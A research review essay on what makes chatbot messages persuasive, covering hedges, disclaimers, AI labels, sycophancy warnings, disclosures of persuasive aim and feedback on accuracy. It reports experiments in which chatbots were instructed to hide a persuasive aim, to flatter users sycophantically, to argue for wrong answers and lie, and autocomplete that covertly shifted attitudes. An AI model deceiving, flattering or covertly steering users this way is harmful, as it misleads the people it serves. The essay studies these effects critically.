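Chatbots can also hedge when they argue for an opinion, which might make the argument less persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment that tested this with 304 people in the US, using factual claims as well as opinions.

Each participant judged 12 opinions and 12 factual claims. The opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post controversial views for others to challenge. For each item, participants set a slider between 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read a message from an AI, and set the slider again. The slider could not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side. On opinions, the AI supported the participant's first view half the time and otherwise opposed it. On factual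 claims, it answered a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. These answers were always right, but participants didn't know that, and Wu and colleagues asked them not to look anything up.

A language model wrote the messages. The less detailed ones gave one source and one key fact, and the more detailed ones gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The model first wrote in its ordinary style, which contained no hedges. Wu and colleagues then had it write a hedged version, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and an assertive version, with phrases such as "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say". Every participant saw all six combinations of detail and tone.

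### Measuring shifts and switches

Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each slider position, so a positive number means "true" or "agree" and a negative one means "false" or "disagree". Let x₁ be a person's belief before the message and x₂ the belief after it. Let a be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁),

and a belief switch occurs when x₁ × x₂ < 0, which means that the two beliefs lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.

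Suppose someone sets the slider to 70, reads an AI's argument against the claim, and moves to 45. Here x₁ is 20, x₂ is −5 and a is −1. The shift is −1 × (−5 − 20) = 25 points toward the AI, and the product of the two beliefs is −100, so the person has also switched. If they had stopped at 55, they would have shifted by 15 points without switching.

The formula for a switch does not include the variable a, so it also counts people who start on the AI's side and then leave it. Averaged over both tasks, agreement with the AI rose 16 points, from about 57% of trials to about 73%. People switched to the AI's side in 21% of trials, so they must have switched away from it in about 5%, which is roughly one in five of all switches. When the AI opposed people's first view, they switched to its side about half the time.

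| | Hedged | Neutral | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift toward the AI (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Switching, compared with hedged messages | n/a | significantly more | no significant difference |
| Participants' own rating of the AI's influence (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Trials in which people moved away from the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

(The last row follows from the paper's counts of such trials. Its text gives 45.1% for assertive messages, which must be a mistake, because 425 cases in about 2,432 trials is 17.5%. The paper also prints the same average shift, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail. The other averages imply that one of these should be about 14.7. That is presumably the figure for high detail, since the statistical model found that more detail significantly increased the shift.)

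Hedged messages, which introduced an argument with wording such as "I'm not sure", shifted beliefs significantly less than neutral or assertive ones, but still had about two-thirds of the effect of neutral ones. The odds of a switch were also about twice as high after neutral messages as after hedged ones.

Participants misread the AI's position about 10% of the time, with little difference between hedged and assertive messages, so the hedges don't seem to have worked by confusing them. But participants moved away from the AI's position somewhat more often after hedged messages, and Wu and colleagues suggest that expressions of uncertainty reduced their trust in the AI.

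Tone had much less effect on people who started with firm beliefs. The differences in effect between hedged, neutral and assertive messages came mainly from people whose first answer was within 25 points of the midpoint.

### No hedge is different from a mild hedge

Wu and colleagues call the neutral tone "medium confidence" and conclude that a "moderately confident" tone persuades best. The neutral messages were plain statements, with no hedges or words like "undoubtedly", so this result does not show that an AI is most persuasive when it admits a little doubt. Plain statements usually sound fairly sure, and people in an earlier trivia experiment relied on plain answers about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

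The experiment compared fairly strong hedges with no hedges and with added emphasis. It didn't test mild hedges such as "probably", so it can't show whether those persuade more or less than plain statements. Wu and colleagues liken their result to that of the Codenames game, where people trusted an AI most at a medium level of uncertainty. But the AI in that game did express some doubt, unlike the unhedged messages in this experiment.

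The way Wu and colleagues made the messages may also have favoured the neutral tone. The hedged and assertive versions were rewrites of the neutral one with stock phrases added. A sentence like "Undoubtedly, the 2016 Olympics took place in Rio" sounds odd, and any such awkwardness would have weakened only those two versions. Comparing them with each other avoids this problem, and hedged messages had about 80% of the influence of assertive ones.

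### When a smaller shift is a loss

The AI made no errors on the factual claims, so participants who moved toward its answers moved toward the truth. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its answers. If hedging made people move less on these claims, it left them further from the right answer without protecting them from any errors.

A rough calculation extends this to an AI that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right on 90% of factual claims, and people move as far toward its wrong answers as toward its right ones. Using the average shifts in the table, neutral messages would move people about 12.5 points closer to the truth on average (0.9 × 15.6 − 0.1 × 15.6). Hedging every message would lower this to about 8.5 points, while hedging only the wrong ones would raise it to about 13.0.

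Hedging every message would therefore improve beliefs only if the AI were wrong more often than right. Even hedging only the wrong messages would improve beliefs by just half a point, because errors are rare and a hedged message keeps most of its influence.

No such calculation is possible for the opinions, because a smaller shift could equally mean that people resisted a good argument or a bad one. A hedge also doesn't reveal that the AI is trying to persuade anyone, as a disclosure of persuasive intent would.

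It is also unclear how much the hedges reduced people's shifts on opinions specifically. Wu and colleagues average the shifts for each tone across both tasks, and they use a statistical model in which tone has the same effect on facts and opinions. People shifted less on opinions overall (10.9 points, compared with 15.4 on facts), but this doesn't show whether hedges made more or less difference on opinions.

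### Hedging to win an argument

Psychologists who study disagreement recommend hedging to people who want to be heard. Hedging is part of a technique they call conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. A receptive speaker can still disagree as strongly as anyone else. Julia Minson, a Harvard researcher who helped develop the idea, teaches it with the acronym HEAR, which stands for hedging claims, emphasizing agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective, and reframing points in positive terms. She explains on the website DailyGood that a speaker who says "sometimes" or "perhaps" sounds less dogmatic without changing the message, so people are "less tempted to counter-argue".

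If this is right, a hedged argument could change more minds than a blunt one, because the listener spends less effort on rebuttals. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) taught writers a "receptiveness recipe" based on an analysis of which phrases come across as receptive. People saw messages that followed the recipe as more persuasive.

That finding is weak evidence about the effect of hedges alone, because the recipe combined several techniques and hedges seem to be one of the weaker ones. A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, estimates how much each kind of phrase makes a writer seem receptive, using a statistical model fitted to 2,860 short texts that people on the opposing side had rated. Phrases of agreement or acknowledgment, such as "I agree" and "I understand", each had a weight of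 about 0.26, compared with 0.037 for words such as "perhaps" and 0.047 for phrases such as "I think". Hedges are more common than the other phrases, which offsets some of the difference. Multiplying each weight by how often people used the phrases gives about 0.27 for agreement, 0.12 for acknowledgment and 0.07 for hedges.

In one of the follow-up's experiments, 729 people wrote replies to a political opponent, about half of them after training in receptiveness. Another 2,328 people, who disagreed with the writers, then responded. Those who received a reply from a trained writer were more receptive in return, though their language changed only about a seventh as much as training had changed the writers' language. They also thought better of the writer and of other people on the writer's side. This fits Minson's claim that receptive language makes people less combative. But the researchers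 measured how people replied and what they thought of their opponents, both of which can improve without people changing their minds about the policy.

A field experiment on immigration suggests that people can become less defensive without becoming easier to persuade. AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* reports that canvassing-style conversations were more pleasant and people less defensive when the speaker listened well and without judgment. But good listening didn't make the speaker's message more persuasive. A compelling personal story shifted attitudes durably whether or not the speaker had listened well. Listening is different from hedging, but the argument for hedging also assumes that making people less defensive helps change their minds.

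### Experts who admit doubt

Other research suggests that hedging can make a message more persuasive by surprising people. In marketing experiments from 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala found that non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, while experts were more persuasive when they admitted some uncertainty. Tormala told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that experts gained influence by expressing "minor doubts" about their own opinions. He and Karmarkar reasoned that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure, so a source who does the opposite is more intriguing and gets more attention. On this theory, a chatbot that people regard as an expert could persuade them better by hedging.

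The finding did not replicate in a larger test. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second of the three experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Experts were 0.28 standard deviations more persuasive when they expressed certainty, the reverse of the original result. For non-experts, certainty made no significant difference. The results fit a simpler rule called the confidence heuristic, which is that people find any source more convincing when it sounds sure.

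Oba and Berger, whose work on first-person hedges Kim and colleagues used in their medical experiment, also found that confidence helps. In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, they asked people to imagine hearing that a used car was in good shape. When the opinion came from a trusted mechanic, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" (4.88 compared with 4.53 on a seven-point scale). When it came from someone who knew little about cars, the wording made no difference. Hedging therefore made the expert less persuasive, which Karmarkar and Tormala's theory rules out.

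Two of Oba and Berger's experiments compared hedges with no hedge, which helps fill the gap that Wu and colleagues left. In each experiment, 111 people chose between two articles after reading a comment that recommended the longer one.

| Wording of the recommendation | People who chose the recommended article |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
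| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" removed most of the recommendation's influence, while "I believe" did not measurably reduce it. No hedge made the recommendation more influential than the plain statement did. With about 37 people per group, chance could hide a difference of around 20 percentage points, so a mild hedge might still increase or reduce influence somewhat. Because the hedges differed so much in their effects, it is risky to generalise to all hedging from Wu and colleagues' results, which came from phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" that are closer in meaning to "I guess" than to "I believe".

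Expressing doubt may still help persuade some audiences. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Seeming more expert probably makes an adviser more persuasive, though the two aren't the same.

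Hagmann and Loewenstein (2018), in *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs*, suggest why expressing doubt might make a message more persuasive on emotional subjects. They argue that people value some beliefs for their own sake and avoid information that threatens those beliefs. A very confident opponent may put such people on guard, so a less direct approach could persuade them more. Wu and colleagues' results partly fit this theory, since assertive wording lost most of its advantage over hedges among people with firm beliefs. But the theory would also need hedges to persuade those people more than assertive wording did, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

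### From human speakers to chatbots

An AI can easily learn to sound receptive. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite replies to people who had asked on Reddit whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The original replies, written by humans or models, told these people that they were in the wrong. The rewrites kept that verdict but added hedges, acknowledgment and other signs of receptiveness.

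In a pre-registered experiment, 200 people compared the two versions. They rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the receptive versions of the models' own replies only 0.13 points higher. They also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to a receptive reply, and they would be more likely to go to its author for advice. The preference held even among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong.

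However, these opinions came from bystanders. The people whose behaviour the replies criticised took no part, so the experiment can't show whether receptive wording would have changed their minds. As in the earlier research, the rewrites also changed several features of the language at once, so it is unclear how much of the preference was due to the hedges.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 participants had spoken conversations with a language model about their own views on the merits of feminism. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for one side, argue for the other, or stay non-directive. Nearly all the conversations contained "social sycophancy", which covers flattering and accommodating behaviour. It affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions changed.

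Isley and colleagues show that receptive language, including indirectness and validation, strongly affects common measures of social sycophancy. The result from Frantzi and colleagues is therefore some evidence against the idea that a soft manner makes an AI more persuasive. The evidence is limited because Frantzi and colleagues didn't vary the AI's manner at random, and because almost every conversation contained some sycophancy, which left few without it for comparison.

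Another comparison suggests that confident wording is more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz got advice from either a language model or a human paid to persuade them. The models were more persuasive. The humans used hedges about 40% more often, while the models used many more words of extreme emphasis. The researchers suggest that people trusted the models more because the models sounded surer, but the models' advice may have differed in other ways that mattered more. To isolate the effect of hedges, an experimenter would have to randomly vary how the same AI words its advice, as Wu and colleagues did with single messages.

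Tests of single messages can't measure whether people keep talking to the AI, which receptiveness might affect. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a hedged message moved people 10.6 points, compared with 15.6 for a neutral one. If shifts added up across messages, hedges that got people to read about one and a half times as many messages would give an AI the same total influence as neutral wording. Later shifts would probably be smaller as the messages became repetitive, so people would have to read even more.

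Whether hedges keep people in a conversation probably depends on what the hedges cast doubt on. Receptive hedges such as "some people" and "sometimes" narrow a claim and leave room for the other person's view, so an AI that says "this policy may hurt some small businesses" sounds considerate. Hedges about the AI's own knowledge, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer," sound unhelpful. Wu and colleagues' messages used this second kind, as did Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

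An AI that expressed strong doubts about its knowledge would be less persuasive, so a persuader who controls its wording has a reason to leave them out. Adding a phrase such as "I believe" may barely reduce the AI's influence, and could make it seem candid without weakening its argument. The easiest option is to change nothing, because the model in Wu and colleagues' experiment didn't hedge by default, and its default style shifted people's views the most.

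## Warnings that the AI may be wrong or is trying to persuade

A persuader can leave hedges out of its messages, but a law or a company's rules may still require a notice beside the messages. The least specific kind is a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes", which stays the same whether the answer is accurate or made up.

A warning that appears with every answer does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones, just as a score of "70%" beside every answer would not. If users respond only by trusting the AI less, the AI influences them less, but they reject right answers along with wrong ones.

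A standing notice could still help by correcting users who think the AI never errs, or by making people more careful with every answer, as randomly placed hedges seem to have done in the medical experiment.

Reminding people that AI makes mistakes can help only a little, because most already know it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said it never does. These people would learn more from an error rate than from a reminder, and some asked for an error rate.

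Participants also marked the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for each one who disliked it, but for "AI can make mistakes" the ratio was only 1.5 to 1. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to tell users how to check answers and to avoid vague, repeated warnings. But the survey measured which wording people liked, and people may like a reminder to check without acting on it.

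### A reminder to verify

Bo and colleagues also tested a reminder in the experiment where they marked improbable words. About a hundred people saw advice from GPT-4o that always ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a remark that the AI might not know the full context.

On the law school logic questions, the reminder seemed to make people more selective. When their first answer differed from the advice, they accepted wrong advice 44% of the time instead of 56%, and right advice 71% of the time instead of 66%. That raises d′, a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, from about 0.26 to 0.70. Marking improbable words had lowered acceptance of both kinds of advice.

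It is unclear whether the reminder made people think harder. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, and those who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't.

The result is also fragile. With the reminder, the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers tested three interventions on several measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. Final accuracy didn't change significantly. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time.

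*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a larger experiment, found a similar pattern in people's judgments. In it, 419 people rated the accuracy of text from a language model, some of it genuine and some with minor or major fabrications. A warning lowered their ratings of the fabricated text but had no significant effect on their ratings of the genuine text. It also led them to click "dislike" more often, but hardly changed how often they liked or shared the text. A general warning can therefore make people more discerning if they're able to spot the errors themselves. It would help less with the medical questions in earlier sections, which most people couldn't answer from memory.

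### Do disclaimers create overconfidence?

A disclaimer might also backfire if users take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that this happens. The paper's subtitle includes the claim that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions", but its study can't support that claim.

In the study, 52 people, most of them highly educated, rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer. Others had one at the end, in either small type or bold, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer for the AI passages read "This is general information about AI systems and may be inaccurate or incomplete". For each passage, participants rated their trust, how likely the information was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, all from 1 to 5. This produced 378 sets of ratings.

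Participants made no decisions, and the study didn't compare their confidence with how often the passages were right, so it could not detect overconfidence. Trust averaged 3.94, which may have been reasonable for general advice that the researcher had checked by hand. The paper would need to compare trust in passages with and without disclaimers to show that disclaimers raise trust. The study collected ratings for both kinds of passage, but the paper reports trust only by subject and by whether the passage used persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

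The ratings of the disclaimers' influence are also hard to interpret. They averaged 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer, so participants were evidently not reporting the effect of something they had read. The differences between placements were not significant. The ratings also can't show that people ignore banners, which Todkar suggests because influence in the AI passages averaged 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without a disclaimer.

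The evidence for the "transparency paradox" comes from participants' written comments. One person said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This shows that a reader can react this way, and the earlier finding that moderate doubt raised trust during a word game makes the reaction more plausible. But the comments don't show how common the reaction is or whether it leads to worse decisions.

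### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about a particular fault, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In their pre-registered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, writing eight messages each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

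One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

| Difference from the group with no label (in standard deviations) | Basic AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
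|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

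(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

The two detailed warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on whether they meant to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The warnings had small effects on opinion, and their effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11) was barely larger than their effect on belief in being right (−0.09). Only one of these last two effects was significant, but chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02 between them.

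The researchers also decided in advance to count a label as having no meaningful effect only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two detailed warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither meets this criterion. The best evidence that a label had no effect is for the third banner and people's intention to repair the conflict, where the interval excludes an improvement larger than 0.09.

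The experiment also didn't measure how much the chatbot influenced people, because all four groups talked to a sycophantic chatbot and the researchers asked about the conflict only afterwards. Earlier experiments found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts, but without a group that talked to an ordinary chatbot, this experiment can't show how much of that harm remained despite a label.

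Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them, if that gap is real. The first is that labels change people's considered judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The data fit this explanation, because neither warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. But the researchers didn't vary those feelings separately, so they can't show that the feelings caused the influence.

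They also suggest that people think a general warning applies to others but not to themselves, though the experiment didn't measure this. Lastly, they suggest that a label makes people wrongly feel that they understand the system, so they rely on it more. This idea comes from other research and fits these results poorly, because people who saw the detailed warnings felt, if anything, slightly less sure that they were in the right.

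A simpler explanation is that these banners, like any standing notice, couldn't show people whether they were wrong in their particular conflict. The banners warned only that a chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong. An honest friend or the other person in the conflict would be a better source, since the chatbot has only the user's account.

### "This is AI" and "this is trying to change your opinion"

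Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. A week earlier, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. The study assigned each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policy issues. Participants rated the policy on three 100-point sliders, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

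A control group saw no notice. Before the chat, a second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their conversation partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card had the same label and added "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". It also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions and explained that the chatbot would not admit its aim. Their banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

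| | No notice | AI label | AI label and persuasive aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the chatbot's position (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Recalled the label, or the aim where disclosed | n/a | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Voiced disagreement during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label did not change persuasion. Its estimated effect compared with the control group was 0.1 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points, the limit they had set in advance. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the sycophancy experiment provided.

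Disclosing the aim reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), leaving about half of the shift. The reduction was probably larger among people who took in the disclosure. If the disclosure affected only those who later remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

Some of the reduction may be only in what people reported, since someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that their opinion changed. The experiment also favoured the disclosure by keeping people on the page with the card for at least ten seconds. On an ordinary website, many would skip it. Others might read it and leave, which would protect them completely, but the experiment required at least two rounds of chat.

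### Why the AI label made no difference

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, 98% knew this, and 29.5% remembered a label they had never seen.

But labels can fail to reduce persuasion even when they tell people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had. With a label attributing it to an "expert AI model", 94.6% believed an AI had written it. Yet the label changed persuasion by only 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), while the messages shifted readers' views by 9.7 points on average.

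The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues also point out that their messages relied on facts and logic, which tend to persuade people whoever the author is. The reliance on facts and logic seems a better explanation than prior knowledge because it covers both experiments, and it also fits the different results for pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A statistic is just as true or false when an AI cites it, but a picture is evidence of an event only if the event took place in front of a camera, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it.

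### Why disclosing the aim worked

Someone arguing for a policy can choose only the facts that favour it, so even true facts from that person should change a reader's mind less than the same facts from a balanced summary. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an automated check against web sources rated 95.7% of the chatbot's factual claims as accurate. The disclosure therefore gave people good reason to suspect that the chatbot had left out other facts, but little reason to think the ones it gave were false.

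Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation is that people resist persuasion when they recognise the attempt. People who saw the disclosure reported being more aware of being persuaded (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale) and arguing back more in their heads (by 0.49 points). They were also twice as likely to voice disagreement in the chat. They did not become significantly angrier, so irritation is a less likely cause. But the questions about awareness and arguing back came after the final attitude rating, so people who hadn't changed their minds may simply have remembered arguing more. The experiment also can't show which part of the card mattered, because it disclosed the chatbot's aim, its methods and its instruction to hide the aim all together.

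Another experiment supports the idea that people argue back. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus among economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. One group of them also read about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

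Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so persuasion was 28% lower. People who read this warning also wrote more and argued more during the conversation, before giving their final rating, so it is less likely that they only remembered arguing.

Another group read that AI systems may be biased in some way and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Both warnings about party bias reduced persuasion significantly more than this general notice. People seem to resist more when they know which way the AI is biased, perhaps because they know which claims to argue with.

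Warning people about an AI's bias doesn't always protect them from it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' views moved toward it. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers in the second experiment warned some people about the bias before they started and others just afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

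The difference may come from how each AI influences people. A chatbot that defends a policy gives people a position to argue against, while a suggested phrase becomes part of their own sentence. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users, so resisting it means arguing against their own views. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same warning for all three kinds of AI.

### Less persuaded, but not always better informed

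Warnings, like hedges on true claims, can do harm when they make people less likely to move toward an accurate view. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who began with a firm belief that most economists reject, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

The downside is less clear in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the chatbot argued for policies that people can reasonably disagree about. A shift of 6.3 points may be closer than 13.1 to what a one-sided set of mostly true facts warrants, but the researchers didn't measure what the right shift would be. They could have estimated it by giving another group the best facts from both sides.

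Such a disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. People who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, so a campaign has good reason to omit the disclosure or to describe its aim as "providing information". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. The EU's rules on political advertising already require advertisers to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots.

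## Telling users whether the AI was right

A disclosure works only if whoever runs the chatbot writes it honestly. Users would depend less on that honesty if they could learn from experience how often the AI is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four pre-registered experiments that tested whether users can learn this. In each, participants talked to the same adviser five times.

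Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of people in a trial run knew that. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

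In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In every group it agreed with the participant on two of the four, so people couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The instructions warned everyone that the adviser "may not always be correct".

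| People who took the AI's side on the last question | AI right on all four earlier questions | AI right on two | AI wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People unsure of their own answer** | | | |
| Correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **People sure of their own answer, and right** | | | |
| Correct answers shown | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| Correct answers not shown | 38% | n/a | 48% |
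| One-line hint instead of a chat, correct answers shown | 25% | n/a | 6% |
| One-line hint instead of a chat, correct answers not shown | 19% | n/a | 16% |

When people didn't see the correct answers, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how often they sided with it. Unsure people did so about 90% of the time even when it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. The gap between 48% and 38% among confident people could be due to chance.

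People who saw the correct answers discounted the bad adviser. But for the confident group, the last question was always one they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. So the 67% are people who let a previously reliable chatbot talk them out of a right answer. Without feedback, 38% let the same chatbot do this. With about 50 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

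Feedback thus reduced overreliance on the bad adviser and increased it on the good one. People learned from it which adviser to rely on, but they couldn't tell from it that the good adviser's fifth answer was wrong. A warning on that answer might have helped. But Jones and colleagues did not vary displayed uncertainty, so their experiments can't show whether a confidence score or a hedge would have protected anyone, with or without feedback.

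### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that unsure people who were never shown the correct answers relied on the chatbot about as much as those who had seen it get everything right. They had expected people to distrust it at first and defer to it once it had proved reliable. In the first experiment, where people saw the correct answers, those who disagreed with a chatbot that was right half the time went with its answer 77% of the time on the first question and 54% on the fourth. For a chatbot that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

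The researchers conclude that people lose trust in chatbots rather than gain it. This fits the unsure participants better than the confident ones. The unsure participants' rate of 90% had little room to rise, but seeing the chatbot proved right seems to have made the confident participants much easier to mislead.

The chatbot still influenced unsure people after making four mistakes in a row. Jones and colleagues estimated that someone whose confidence in their own answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a (1 − c)/2 chance of changing sides without being persuaded. That chance averaged 40% for the unsure group, but 61% of them followed the chatbot that had always been wrong, even though the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

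They also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. Someone who mistakes deceit for honest error may keep trusting the same adviser on other subjects.

### Human advisers and true claims

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. They already agreed with the chatbot more often in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record.

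Only the chatbot became more persuasive with a good record. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the humans defended right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". These advisers were ordinary people arguing for answers that the researchers had assigned, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a lawyer.

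False claims were harder to defend than true ones, but mainly against people who were already confident in their own answer, so unsure users could not rely on this in place of feedback. Across the four experiments, the chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 71% when it didn't, in conversations where its record could not affect the comparison. The researchers estimated the gap at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. People who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation followed false hints about as often as true ones.

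Part of the advantage may come from the chatbot conceding. In one question, participants had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half the size it has on day ten. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

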